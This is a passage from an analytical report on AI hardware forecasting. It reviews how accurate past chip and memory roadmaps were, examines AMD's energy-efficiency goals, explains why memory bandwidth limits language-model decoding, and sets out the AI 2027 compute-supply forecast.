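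The phrase "full production" was a poor guide to delivery dates. Chips in production still have to be built into racks and tested. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that Rubin was in full production, but CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) noted that Nvidia's partners would not sell products until the second half of the year. At the end of May, Nvidia (2026) described Rubin as "ramping into full production", with production shipments due in the autumn. Shipments began in August, according to HotHardware's report on Nvidia's quarterly results.

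### HBM standards and the chips that used them

JEDEC, the standards body for computer memory, publishes a specification for each HBM generation. Forecasters can also compare products with the figures in these specifications.

| Generation | Standard published | Bandwidth per stack in the standard | Early product | Bandwidth per stack in that product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | October 2013 | 128 GB/s | AMD Fury X, 2015 | 128 GB/s |
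| HBM2 | January 2016 | 256 GB/s | Nvidia P100, 2016 | about 180 GB/s |
| HBM3 | January 2022 | 819 GB/s | Nvidia H100, 2022 | 670 GB/s |
| HBM4 | April 2025 | about 2,050 GB/s | Nvidia Rubin, 2026 | about 2,750 GB/s |

Each new generation of HBM reached a processor within two years of its standard's publication, and often within one. Memory makers develop their stacks while the committee is still writing the standard, so its publication mainly confirms that products are close. The standard is a less reliable guide to speed than to timing. The P100's memory ran at 70% of the standard speed for its generation and the H100's at about 80%, while Rubin's specification exceeds the standard by a third. Nvidia's original figure of 13 TB/s for Rubin required only about 1,600 GB/s from each of its eight stacks, well below the HBM4 standard, which was a clue in 2025 that the figure might be cautious.

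The intervals between HBM generations are irregular, at about two, six and three years. Faster versions such as HBM2E and HBM3E came out between some of the generations, so a forecaster who counted only the numbered generations would have missed several increases in bandwidth.

Longer-range announcements about HBM have been fairly accurate. In 2013 Nvidia presented a future GPU called Volta, which would follow its 2014 generation and have stacked memory with 1 TB/s of bandwidth. It then added another generation, Pascal, before Volta, and sold the first Volta chip in 2017 with 900 GB/s. The announcement, made four years ahead, was right about stacked memory and only 11% too high on bandwidth. In April 2024 the memory maker SK Hynix planned to mass-produce HBM4 from 2026, and HBM4 reached customers in Rubin that year. Nvidia plans to use a faster version, HBM4E, in Rubin Ultra in the second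 half of 2027.

### Intel's late node, cancelled accelerator and abandoned memory

Intel's 10 nm process helps balance a sample of chips that succeeded. In 2012, Intel planned to start making chips on the process in 2015. It later moved the date to 2016, then to the second half of 2017, and shipped 10 nm processors in volume in 2019. The company was trying to pack transistors 2.7 times as densely as in the previous node, without EUV lithography, and too many of the chips were defective. Each revised date was only one or two years away when Intel gave it, so even short-range forecasts were unreliable while the defect problem was unsolved.

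Intel planned for Falcon Shores to combine a CPU and GPUs in one package, much as AMD's exascale concepts had. In 2023 it dropped the CPU and moved the launch to 2025, and in January 2025 it decided to use the chip only for internal testing. This might not have made a forecast of total AI computing power much less accurate, since customers could buy other companies' accelerators. But anyone who counted every announced product would have included computing power that Intel never delivered.

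In July 2015, Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint, a non-volatile memory meant to fill the gap between main memory and flash storage. They advertised it as having up to 1,000 times the speed and endurance of flash and 10 times the density of conventional main memory. Intel promised products for 2016 and began selling them in 2017 under the name Optane. Its first data-centre drive responded in about 10 microseconds, roughly a tenth of a flash drive's response time.

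The advertised speed referred to the memory material, not a complete drive. Suppose a flash drive takes 90 microseconds to answer a request, of which 80 are spent reading the flash and 10 on the controller, connection and software. Making the material 1,000 times as fast reduces the 80 microseconds to 0.08 but leaves the other 10 unchanged, so the drive becomes only about nine times as fast. Later modules that plugged in beside main memory avoided some of these delays but did not go on general sale until 2019.

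Optane drives were still among the fastest of their time, but customers did not buy enough of them to bring the cost down, and flash and ordinary memory kept getting cheaper. Micron gave up the technology in 2021 and Intel in 2022. The companies had correctly identified slow storage as a bottleneck and built a working product that addressed it, but a forecaster also needed to consider whether it would sell.

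### Optical links

Silicon photonics uses chipmaking methods to build components that send and receive data as light. Intel demonstrated a complete link running at 50 gigabits a second in 2010. It began shipping 100-gigabit modules commercially in 2016, after a delay in 2015. These modules plug into the front of a switch, so the data still travels electrically across the circuit board to the switch chip. This uses considerable power at high speeds.

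Co-packaged optics shorten the electrical path by putting the optical components in the same package as the switch chip. Intel demonstrated such a switch in 2020, and Broadcom delivered one to customers in 2024. In March 2025, Nvidia promised two families of co-packaged switches, one for InfiniBand networks later that year and one for Ethernet in 2026. By the end of May 2026, Nvidia had the Ethernet switches in production, with the cloud companies CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle among the first adopters. Nvidia called them the first co-packaged switches with 200-gigabit-per-second electrical lanes.

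The technique therefore took about six years to go from Intel's demonstration to production by Nvidia, the largest AI chip maker. Nvidia correctly announced the Ethernet date a year ahead. The claimed benefits are harder to assess. In 2025 Nvidia advertised 3.5 times the power efficiency of networks with plug-in modules, and in 2026 it advertised 5 times. Both figures are Nvidia's own and cover the network's optical equipment, which uses only part of a data centre's power.

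In late 2026, optical links connect racks and buildings, and are moving closer to the switch chips. Inside a Rubin rack, the GPUs still exchange data over copper. AMD pictured optical connections from the processor package in 2012, but the mainstream accelerators in the table do not have them.

### AMD's laptop efficiency goal for 2020

AMD has also set public five- or six-year goals for energy efficiency. They make an unusually good test because the company published the formula, the baseline and yearly results.

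| Goal | Baseline | Claimed result | Industry trend, by AMD's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 times by 2020 | Laptop chip of 2014 | 31.8 times | 14.1 times |
| 30 times by 2025 | Server of 2020 with four MI50 GPUs | 37.9 times | about 12 times |
| 20 times by 2030 | Rack of 2024 with MI300X GPUs | 4.0 times by mid-2026 | about 7 times |

For the 2020 goal, AMD averaged the gains in CPU and GPU speed and divided the result by the change in a laptop's typical energy use. Cutress (2020), in *AMD Succeeds in its 25x20 Goal*, found that speed had risen 5-fold and energy use had fallen 6.3-fold, for a combined efficiency gain of 31.8-fold. The energy measure depended heavily on the laptop's idle power, which matters for battery life but has little to do with AI chips that run near full load all day.

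Cutress considered the 2014 chip, Kaveri, a very low baseline. Its successor, Carrizo, scored 3.5 times as high on efficiency one year later, although it was only 23% faster. From Carrizo to the final chip in 2020, efficiency rose by a factor of 9.1. AMD (2020) gave the historical trend as a doubling every 1.57 years, which also comes to a factor of 9.1 over five years. All of AMD's lead over the trend therefore came in the first year, from a chip that its engineers must already have been designing when the company set the goal.

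The gains also came from a different source than AMD had planned. It had expected software to make much more use of the GPU alongside the CPU. CPU scores rose more than sevenfold, well above AMD's projections, and made up for a GPU gain of only 2.6 times. Sam Naffziger, a senior AMD engineer, told Cutress that the company would barely have reached a 20-fold gain without TSMC's 7 nm process. Cutress also found errors in the data, which AMD corrected after he asked about them.

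### AMD's server goal for 2025

The next goal covered servers for AI training and scientific computing. Papermaster (2022), in *AMD 30x25 Energy Efficiency Goal in High-Performance Computing and AI-Training*, set out the formula, which amounts to a weighted average:

score = (science share × gain in 64-bit efficiency) + (AI share × gain in low-precision efficiency)

AI and science were weighted by their projected shares of electricity consumption in 2025, which were 87% and 13% in the final version. *Advancing Data Center Sustainability* says that AMD updated these projections every year and that AI's growth increased its weight. The change was reasonable, because the goal was meant to reflect worldwide energy use. It also raised AMD's score, because the company's newest chips had improved much more at AI arithmetic than at 64-bit arithmetic.

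The goal in AMD (2021) was less ambitious than it looked. The baseline machine used the MI50, a GPU from 2018. When AMD announced the goal, it was already selling the MI50's successor, the MI100, which scored 3.9. Reaching 30 therefore required a further gain of 7.7 times in four years. The industry trend of about 12 times in five years is equivalent to 7.3 times in four. A forecaster who applied this trend to the MI100 would have expected a score of about 28, so the announced goal added very little to that forecast.

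Lower precision probably accounts for much of the final result. The 2021 formula gave 16-bit formats as examples of AI arithmetic but did not rule out shorter ones. *How AMD Is Advancing the 30x25 Energy Efficiency Goal* (Naffziger, 2023) repeated those examples and reported a score of 13.5 for the MI300A. A year later AMD claimed 28.3 for the MI300X, a chip of the same generation with a third more GPU dies. In *Accelerating Energy Efficiency at AMD*, Naffziger credited better software and mentioned new support for 8-bit arithmetic, but did not say which format was used for the score. The MI300X runs 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit rate, according to AMD (2024).

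A rough calculation supports the same conclusion for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AMD: On Track to Improve Accelerated Datacenter Efficiency* reported that each MI50 in the baseline machine reached 21.6 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and that the whole machine drew 1,582 watts. The MI355X has a rated 16-bit peak of about 2,500 TFLOP/s, 116 times as much. Four of them can draw 5,600 watts, 3.5 times the power of the entire baseline machine. Performance per watt therefore rises by a factor of at most 33, even if the chips run at their full rated speed and the rest of the server uses no power.

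The score falls to about 27 when the estimate allows 400 watts for the host processor and includes the 64-bit part of the formula, where efficiency rose only about fourfold. AMD claimed 37.9, a score that also adjusts for the time machines spend idle. The estimate is therefore not exact, but AMD's score almost certainly includes 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic throughout, AMD would probably have missed its goal.

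Shorter number formats save energy when a model works well with them, so it is fair to count them as efficiency gains. In one test with the language model DeepSeek R1, the same MI355X produced 2.3 times as many tokens per second with 4-bit arithmetic as with 8-bit, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · MI355X · Precision Comparison*. But shortening formats further has little left to add, so a forecaster should separate this gain from hardware improvements before extending the trend.

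### AMD's rack goal for 2030

AMD (2025) announced the third goal when it launched the MI355X. The goal covers a whole rack and counts memory and interconnect bandwidth as well as arithmetic, which better matches how language models run. AMD combines the gains in the three specifications into one figure for training and one for inference (running finished models). It divides each figure by the change in the rack's power and averages the two results.

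The company has since changed the weights for inference:

| Part of the inference score | Weight in 2025 | Weight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 45% | 35% |
| Memory bandwidth | 32.5% | 50% |
| Interconnect within the rack | 22.5% | 15% |

AMD attributes the change to experience with recent racks and models. It probably did not make the goal easier, because memory bandwidth has usually improved more slowly than arithmetic. The MI355X has 1.5 times the bandwidth of the MI300X but only 1.3 times as much per watt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside the Instinct MI355X*. Still, a score under the 2026 weights measures progress toward a slightly different goal from the one AMD set in 2025.

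AMD's formula also includes a mix of number formats for each year, which AMD sets on the assumption that developers will keep moving to shorter ones. For inference, 16-bit operations fall from 66% of the total in 2024 to 15% in 2026, while 4-bit operations rise from nothing to 40%. If each halving of the bits doubles the speed, this shift roughly doubles the arithmetic part of the inference score. The corresponding shift in training adds about 30%. With AMD's weights, the new formats would raise the whole score by about a quarter even if the hardware improved in no other way.

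In 2025 AMD was slightly behind schedule, reaching 1.7 instead of the planned 1.9. AMD (2026) then claimed 4.0 by mid-2026, ahead of the planned 3.2. That result is provisional because AMD did not yet have full measurements for its new MI455X and filled the gaps with modelled figures. It expects the final number to be within 5% of the estimate.

AMD also illustrates the goal by saying that about two racks in 2030 will do the work of 570 from 2024. That would cut the number of racks nearly 300-fold but electricity use only 20-fold, so each 2030 rack would draw about 14 times as much power. A forecaster who measured efficiency by the number of racks would overstate the gain by the same factor.

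### Accuracy one, three and ten years ahead

Products announced up to about a year and a half ahead arrived within a few months of their announced dates, and their memory capacity was within about 12% of the announced figures. Four of the five announced bandwidth figures were almost exact, and the fifth was far too low. Short-range promises can still fail badly, as Intel's 10 nm process did because of unsolved manufacturing problems, and as 3D XPoint did because the component's speed was advertised as if it were the product's.

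Outcomes varied much more for products announced around three years ahead. SK Hynix was right about HBM4 two years ahead, and Nvidia was nearly right about Volta's bandwidth four years ahead. With similar lead times, Intel was four years late with a process and cancelled an accelerator. A forecast this far ahead needs to allow for delay and include a probability that the product will never arrive.

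No company in this group published a product schedule for ten years ahead. The closest substitutes are AMD's 2012 concept and the 2008 exascale study, which were close on some quantities but off by a factor of four on arithmetic per package and by seven years on the target date. AMD's efficiency goals covered shorter periods of five or six years, but the company chose its own baselines and adjusted some of the measurements during those periods.

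These dozen or so cases come from a handful of companies and were chosen because they are well documented, so they cannot be used to estimate a reliable success rate. Even if the five accelerators that reached the market were a random sample and all counted as on time, the true share of late chips could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The five are not a random sample, because chips that never reached customers were excluded.

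## Memory bandwidth and interconnect as the declared bottlenecks of language models

Nvidia's roadmap was least accurate about Rubin's memory bandwidth, which is often the specification that matters most when a language model generates text. Engineers at Google, Nvidia and Intel have publicly named memory as a main limit on text generation. Simple calculations support them, but measurements show that the limit depends on how many people use the model at once and how much text it has to keep in context.

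### Why decode waits for memory

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt together, so each weight it fetches from memory (one of the numbers the model learned in training) serves thousands of tokens. In decode, each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to produce them one at a time. For every token it must:

1. read the model's active weights from memory, layer by layer, because the memory on the chip itself is far too small to hold them;
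2. read the KV cache, a stored record of all the earlier tokens in the conversation;
3. perform about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight;
4. add the new token to the cache and start again.

The reading sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second for one sequence ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model with 70 billion weights, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 70 GB. If the cache is small enough to ignore, the limits are:

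| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 48 |
| H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 69 |
| B200 | 8 TB/s | 114 |

Each token takes about 140 billion operations. An H100 at its rated speed completes these in 0.07 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Decode performs two operations per byte read, and arithmetic becomes an H100's limit only at about 600.

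Developers can speed up decoding without faster memory. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data read from memory. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that speculative decoding triples decode throughput for a given number of users. It doesn't speed up prefill, so the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times. Developers can also split a model across several chips that read their shares simultaneously, but then the chips have to exchange results.

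### Batching, long contexts and sparse models

Companies that run language models serve many users in one batch. The chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, but it has to read a separate KV cache for each user:

total tokens per second ≤ batch size × bandwidth ÷ (weight bytes + batch size × cache bytes per user)

Suppose each user of the 70 GB model has a 1 GB cache. An H100 has 10 GB left after the weights, enough for ten users, and can produce at most about 420 tokens a second in total. An H200 has room for 71 users and can produce at most about 2,400. Its total output is 5.8 times as high with only 1.4 times the bandwidth, because its larger capacity allows a much bigger batch. A real server also needs memory for other data, which would change these figures somewhat.

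Long contexts reduce the benefit of batching. Davies, Crago and colleagues calculated in *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) that one user with a 64,000-token context needs 15.75 GB of cache on Llama 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. For 32 users, the caches take 504 GB, more than the weights. They found that even with 32 users, the model performs only about 42 operations per byte.

Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token. Serving a single user at 8 bits per weight therefore requires reading about 37 GB per token, roughly half as much as for the 70 GB model. But all 671 GB have to be in memory, which takes at least nine H100s. In a large batch, different tokens use different weights, so the chips read most of the weights anyway, although each token still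 takes less arithmetic than it would if the model used all its weights.

With enough users, arithmetic can replace memory bandwidth as the limit. Epoch AI analyzed Kimi K2.6, a sparse model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, memory bandwidth limits decode at every batch size, while arithmetic limits prefill. Operators can overlap the two by starting the next batch's prefill on arithmetic units that are waiting for memory during the current batch's decode. With this overlap, arithmetic becomes the limit for the whole rack above about 870 users. With 25,000-token prompts, the threshold falls to about 130 users, because the arithmetic needed to relate tokens to one another grows with the square of the prompt's length.

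Epoch adjusted this calculation to fit 111 real test runs. The chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, though the second figure also includes the effect of time lost moving data between chips. The adjustment cut the rack's estimated throughput by slightly more than a third, from over 600,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The arithmetic shortfall alone would explain nearly all of this drop, which suggests that arithmetic limits a busy rack on short requests, at least when it uses speculative decoding.

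Memory limits decode, so how much it limits an AI service as a whole depends on how much of the work is decode. Davies and colleagues report that DeepSeek assigned ten times as many machines to decode as to prefill, which means the memory limit applied to most of those machines.

### Tests on chips that differ in one respect

Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic units, but the H200's memory has more capacity and 43% more bandwidth. The H200 would be no faster if arithmetic were the only limit, and 43% faster if bandwidth were. Nvidia entered both in the March 2024 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, running the 70-billion-weight model Llama 2. The H200 processed up to 28% more tokens a second than the H100 at the same power, and up to 45% more with a cooling system that let it draw more power. Memory clearly mattered, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of bandwidth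 from that of capacity.

Nvidia's later chips allow roughly the reverse test. A GB300 rack has 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than a GB200 rack and the same memory bandwidth. The MLPerf results in NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language benchmark page, work out as follows for each chip:

| Model | Tokens per second, GB200 | Tokens per second, GB300 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 6,750 | 8,660 | 28% |
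| gpt-oss 120B | 12,220 | 14,530 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 215 | 271 | 26% |

The gains should be close to zero if arithmetic speed had no influence, and near 50% if it were the only influence. The GB300 also has about 54% more memory capacity, which probably contributed. The results for both pairs of chips suggest that more than one resource limits performance when the benchmark measures total throughput.

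Evidence on the interconnect is less consistent. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), from the venture capital firm Wing, cites a SemiAnalysis test in which each B200 chip running DeepSeek R1 produced 941 tokens a second in an ordinary eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack with fast links throughout. But in Nvidia's MLPerf results for the same model, the eight-chip B200 server produced about 7,320 tokens a second per chip, slightly more than the GB200 rack. The tests may have required different speeds for each user. A small server can reach high total throughput if it responds slowly to each user, while a large rack with fast links can serve many users quickly.

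Software can also have a larger effect than any of these hardware differences. According to Wing, AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens a second on one model between February and May 2026, after programmers made three changes to an open-source program. Diagnosing a hardware bottleneck from the February figure would therefore have been a mistake.

### The LIMINAL limit study

Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia Research, wanted to know how fast decode could become with better hardware. Their model, LIMINAL, treats a chip as a few numbers and calculates the time for each token:

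time per token = the larger of (arithmetic time) and (memory time) + synchronisation time

Synchronisation is the time chips spend combining their partial results. The model assumes that this time cannot overlap with other work, that each layer of the language model needs three such exchanges, and that each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips take part. Llama 405B has 126 layers, so synchronisation takes about 0.57 milliseconds per token. That is about 70% of the roughly 0.8 milliseconds needed to read its weights across 128 chips with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth each.

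This explains why adding chips brings diminishing returns. With a 128,000-token context, Davies and colleagues calculated these maximum speeds for a single user of Llama 405B:

| Number of chips | Combined memory bandwidth | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 TB/s | 80 |
| 32 | 128 TB/s | 271 |
| 128 | 512 TB/s | 743 |

Bandwidth rises 16-fold but speed only about ninefold. Faster memory also raises speed by less than it raises bandwidth. The more advanced designs in the study, which have at least 4.5 times as much bandwidth per chip, reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues conclude that synchronisation has to take around one microsecond or much of the extra bandwidth is wasted. They consider more than 2,000 tokens a second achievable for each user, but think 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

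These are upper limits because LIMINAL assumes that chips fetch data at the ideal moment and that software adds no delay. In Epoch's test runs, by contrast, chips achieved less than a third of their rated bandwidth. The study also finds that designs using DRAM, the type of memory inside HBM, give more throughput per dollar and per watt than designs that keep everything in on-chip SRAM. Nvidia's own accelerators use HBM, so an independent check of that finding would be valuable.

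Amazon has since turned to SRAM. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* describes a system, available in limited preview from December 2026, that runs prefill on Amazon's Trainium3 chip and decode on a new SRAM chip. Amazon claims up to 2,200 tokens a second for a programming model called Ergo, compared with just over 400 on Trainium3 alone. That fits LIMINAL's estimate of what is achievable, but the comparison is loose because speed depends heavily on model size.

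### Four proposals from Google's engineers

In January 2026, Xiaoyu Ma and David Patterson of Google set out a research agenda in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. They argue that chips with very high FLOP/s and links designed for high bandwidth suit training but are a poor match for decode, which needs more memory and lower latency.

They argue against relying on HBM largely on economic grounds. HBM's price rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to make, while the price per gigabyte of DDR4, an ordinary type of memory, nearly halved between 2022 and 2025. The capacity of memory dies is also growing more slowly. A fourfold increase used to take three to six years, and the latest is taking more than ten.

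| Proposal | Reason for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth flash: stack flash memory dies as HBM stacks DRAM | About ten times the capacity at similar read bandwidth | Flash wears out when rewritten, and each read takes microseconds to begin |
| Processing near memory: put processors on separate dies close to the memory | Two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt | Less bandwidth than processors built into the memory die itself |
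| Stacking memory on logic | Shorter and more numerous connections, which save energy and can add bandwidth | Heat is harder to remove from a stack |
| Low-latency interconnect | Decode sends many small messages, so delay matters more than bandwidth | Designs that cut delay may reduce bandwidth |

High-bandwidth flash would suit data that rarely changes. A model's weights stay fixed while it serves users, so they could be stored in flash, as could document collections that many users search. The KV cache changes with every token, so it would have to stay in DRAM. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, a flash stack holds 512 GB, while an HBM4 stack with the same bandwidth holds 48 GB. With more memory per chip, a model needs fewer chips, which reduces communication between them.

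The second proposal puts processors on a die near the memory, rather than on the memory die itself as in processing in memory, the approach AMD backed in 2012. Ma and Patterson accept that processing in memory gives more bandwidth per watt, at five to ten times the usual figure. But programmers would have to divide a language model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to communicate. With processors on a nearby die, the pieces can be about a thousand times larger.

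Engineers can put memory close to logic by stacking it on top. The simpler version adds arithmetic units to the base die of an HBM stack, which leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts power two- to threefold. A custom design could use a wider connection to increase bandwidth as well. Decode needs little arithmetic, so the logic could run slowly to limit the heat that made several of AMD's designs fail.

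To cut network delay, Ma and Patterson suggest layouts in which messages cross fewer links, and switches that combine results in transit, as some commercial switches already do. Ma and Patterson also note that models that generate all their tokens at once, instead of one after another, would shift the bottleneck back to arithmetic. A change in software could therefore make the whole agenda less important.

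### How fast each component has grown

Ma and Patterson expect the gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth to keep widening. Whether it has widened so far depends on the period and on whether the comparison uses single chips or all chips sold.

| Comparison | Doubling time, arithmetic | Doubling time, memory bandwidth | Doubling time, interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's 2023 study of 47 accelerators | 2.3 years | about 4 years | none given here |
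| Nvidia GPUs, 2012–2022 | 1.6 years (64-bit) | 2.4 years | none given here |
| From the H100 (2022) to Rubin (2026) | 1.3 years (8-bit) | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| All AI chips in use, according to Epoch in 2026 | 7 months | 6 months | none given here |

The second row converts Ma and Patterson's figures, an 80-fold rise in arithmetic and a 17-fold rise in bandwidth over the decade. It uses 64-bit arithmetic, which language models do not need. The third row uses Nvidia's specifications, including the 8-bit speed it announced for Rubin in 2025. Over the four years it covers, arithmetic rose about 8.3-fold, memory bandwidth 6.6-fold and NVLink bandwidth fourfold, from 0.9 to 3.6 TB/s per GPU. Part of the increase came from putting two large dies in a package instead of one. Latency specifications are much scarcer than bandwidth specifications, so these figures are of little use for judging the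 delay that matters most in decode.

For single chips, the gap between compute and memory bandwidth narrowed slightly from the H100 to the B200, then widened with Rubin. The H100 can fetch about 1.7 bytes from memory for every thousand 8-bit operations, the B200 about 1.8 and Rubin about 1.3. Rubin's figure would have been 0.8 if Nvidia had kept the 13 TB/s bandwidth it first announced.

The last row comes from Epoch AI, which estimated that total computing power was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year and total memory bandwidth by a factor of 4.1. By this measure the gap is closing, mostly because companies are buying so many chips with large amounts of HBM. The gap may not keep closing at that pace because, according to Epoch AI, sales of new computing power have grown more slowly since 2024.

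### The Inference Performance Index

Li's Inference Performance Index for Epoch, published in November 2026, models an agentic task, in which a language model works through many steps and accumulates a long context. Each request adds few new tokens to a large cache, so memory capacity, bandwidth and links between chips affect the index much more than they affect a FLOP/s rating.

The GB300 has only about twice the H200's memory capacity and 1.7 times its bandwidth, which is not enough to explain its eightfold lead on the index. Much of the rest probably comes from the GB300's 72-chip rack. A 500 GB model takes up 44% of the memory in a server with eight H200s, but only 2.4% in the rack. That leaves about 280 GB on each GB300 for users' caches, compared with 79 GB on each H200. Support for 4-bit arithmetic also helps.

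Li calculated that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold, and the Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for that figure. Growth in 8-bit arithmetic was only 2.6-fold, and the report attributes most of the gap to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which supplied about 73% of the inference capacity in mid-2026 but only half of the peak computing power.

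That range covers uncertainty about how many chips companies sold and of what kind, but not errors in the model's estimates of chip performance, such as its overestimate of the GB300's throughput on Kimi K3. If the model overestimates older chips by the same proportion, the growth rate is unaffected. But if it overestimates newer chips by more because their software is less mature, the true growth was slower than 4.6-fold.

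Epoch expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity grew 4.6-fold. The gain from the move to Blackwell was also unusually large, and the next step, from the GB300 to Rubin, is a gain of only about 2.2 times per chip on the index.

Nvidia's own figures are far higher. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks on agentic tasks. For the earlier step from H200 to GB300, Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41 compared with Epoch's eight. Such ratios can be very large when a test requires a speed that the older chip can barely reach, so a forecaster should not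 apply them to chips in general.

### Does naming a bottleneck predict its relief?

At first sight, the index suggests that it does. Engineers named memory and communication as the obstacles, and the capacity that depends on them grew almost twice as fast as arithmetic capacity. A shift in demand cannot have directly caused this result, because Li applied the same task to the chips from both years.

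But demand influenced the choice of task. Long-running agents were becoming more important in 2026, and SemiAnalysis describes how their long conversations strain HBM capacity and force operators to move parts of the cache to slower memory. An index built around short questions could have given a different answer. When Epoch modelled short and long requests in May 2026, it projected about the same growth for both, 3.4 times a year, in line with growth in arithmetic performance.

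Ma and Patterson's paper also came too late to count as a prediction of this growth. Nvidia had announced the B200 nearly two years earlier, and customers had already bought much of the hardware that the index measures. Exascale planners warned about memory in 2008 and 2011, but supercomputers kept losing bandwidth relative to arithmetic for more than a decade afterwards. The planners were right about the problem, but few buyers were willing to pay for a solution.

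Language models sped up the growth of memory bandwidth. If the bandwidth of Nvidia's GPUs had kept growing at its 2012–2022 rate, it would have reached about 10 TB/s in 2026, but Rubin, the 2026 GPU, has 22 TB/s. A forecaster who concluded in 2022 that memory would soon improve faster than its trend would have been right, but could not have learned from the engineers' diagnosis how much faster.

Between the H100 and Rubin, arithmetic speed grew faster than memory bandwidth, although few people were calling arithmetic the main obstacle, and interconnect bandwidth grew more slowly than either. If naming a bottleneck were enough to direct progress towards it, memory and interconnect bandwidth should have grown faster than arithmetic speed. Spending on AI seems to have sped up progress on every part of the chip. There is some evidence of extra effort on memory, since Nvidia raised Rubin's memory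 bandwidth by 70% after announcing the chip but hardly changed its arithmetic speed. Memory also makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though higher memory prices could raise that share without any improvement in performance.

Companies also tend to name the bottleneck that their own products relieve. HotHardware's *Intel Says Memory Bandwidth Drives AI Performance More Than Compute* reports a claim Intel made while promoting faster memory for its server processors. Quartz (2026) reports a competing claim that agents are shifting the bottleneck from GPUs to CPUs. AMD, which sells both, says that systems once had one CPU for every four or eight GPUs and are moving towards equal numbers. A shift in the bottleneck is plausible because agents run ordinary programs between steps, but the ratio of chips sold does not measure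 how long GPUs wait.

### What can be checked, and by when

Ma and Patterson set no dates for their proposals, so a forecaster has to look for them elsewhere or choose a deadline. The table combines the proposals with suppliers' plans.

| Claim | Evidence that would count | First opportunity to check |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth flash is practical | A language model running from stacked flash at close to HBM's read bandwidth | Early 2027, when SanDisk, which first proposed the technology, planned to have the first devices using it |
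| Processing near memory and stacked logic are worth building | An accelerator on sale that does arithmetic in the HBM base die or in logic joined directly to DRAM | Second half of 2027, when Nvidia plans to introduce HBM4E, though it has not promised this feature |
| Network delay can fall | The measured time for 64 to 128 chips to combine their results, against LIMINAL's target of about one microsecond | Now, on existing racks |
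| Arithmetic will keep outgrowing memory bandwidth | Bytes fetched per operation in each new generation | Now for Rubin, where the ratio fell by about a quarter, and late 2027 for Rubin Ultra |

Sample devices would show only that high-bandwidth flash works. Sales matter too, because a working memory technology can still fail to find enough buyers, as 3D XPoint did. For stacked logic, a fair deadline would be January 2031, five years after publication. Without a deadline, supporters could keep saying indefinitely that its success was only delayed.

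Engineers may also relieve the bottleneck in another way. Ma and Patterson consider SRAM-only chips insufficient, because models outgrew them and both Groq and Cerebras later had to add external DRAM. Amazon's system avoids part of that problem by using SRAM only for decode. If it sells widely, Ma and Patterson will have identified the bottleneck correctly but missed one way to relieve it.

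## Compute forecasts built on announced supply plans

Memory limits how many AI chips companies can make as well as how fast each one runs. Forecasters can therefore use the expansion plans of memory makers and other suppliers to estimate how much AI computing power the world will have in two or three years. Dean (2025) did this in *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Data are now available for the first part of the period he forecast.

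### How the AI 2027 forecast works

Dean estimated that the world had 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025. He predicted 100 million by the end of 2027, with growth of about 2.25 times a year, and split that rate into two parts:

growth in computing power produced each year = growth in chip efficiency × growth in chip output ≈ 1.35 × 1.65

Chip efficiency here means computing power per unit of silicon area, not per watt. Dean took its growth rate from a historical trend. Chip output is the total area of AI chips made in a year, counted in H100-sized pieces, so a B200 counts as about two.

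| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Output in H100-sized chips | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Output in H100-equivalents | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Stock at the end of the year, in H100-equivalents | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

Efficiency rises above the trend in 2027 because Dean expected AI companies to automate some of their chip design by then and to make many chips specialised for inference.

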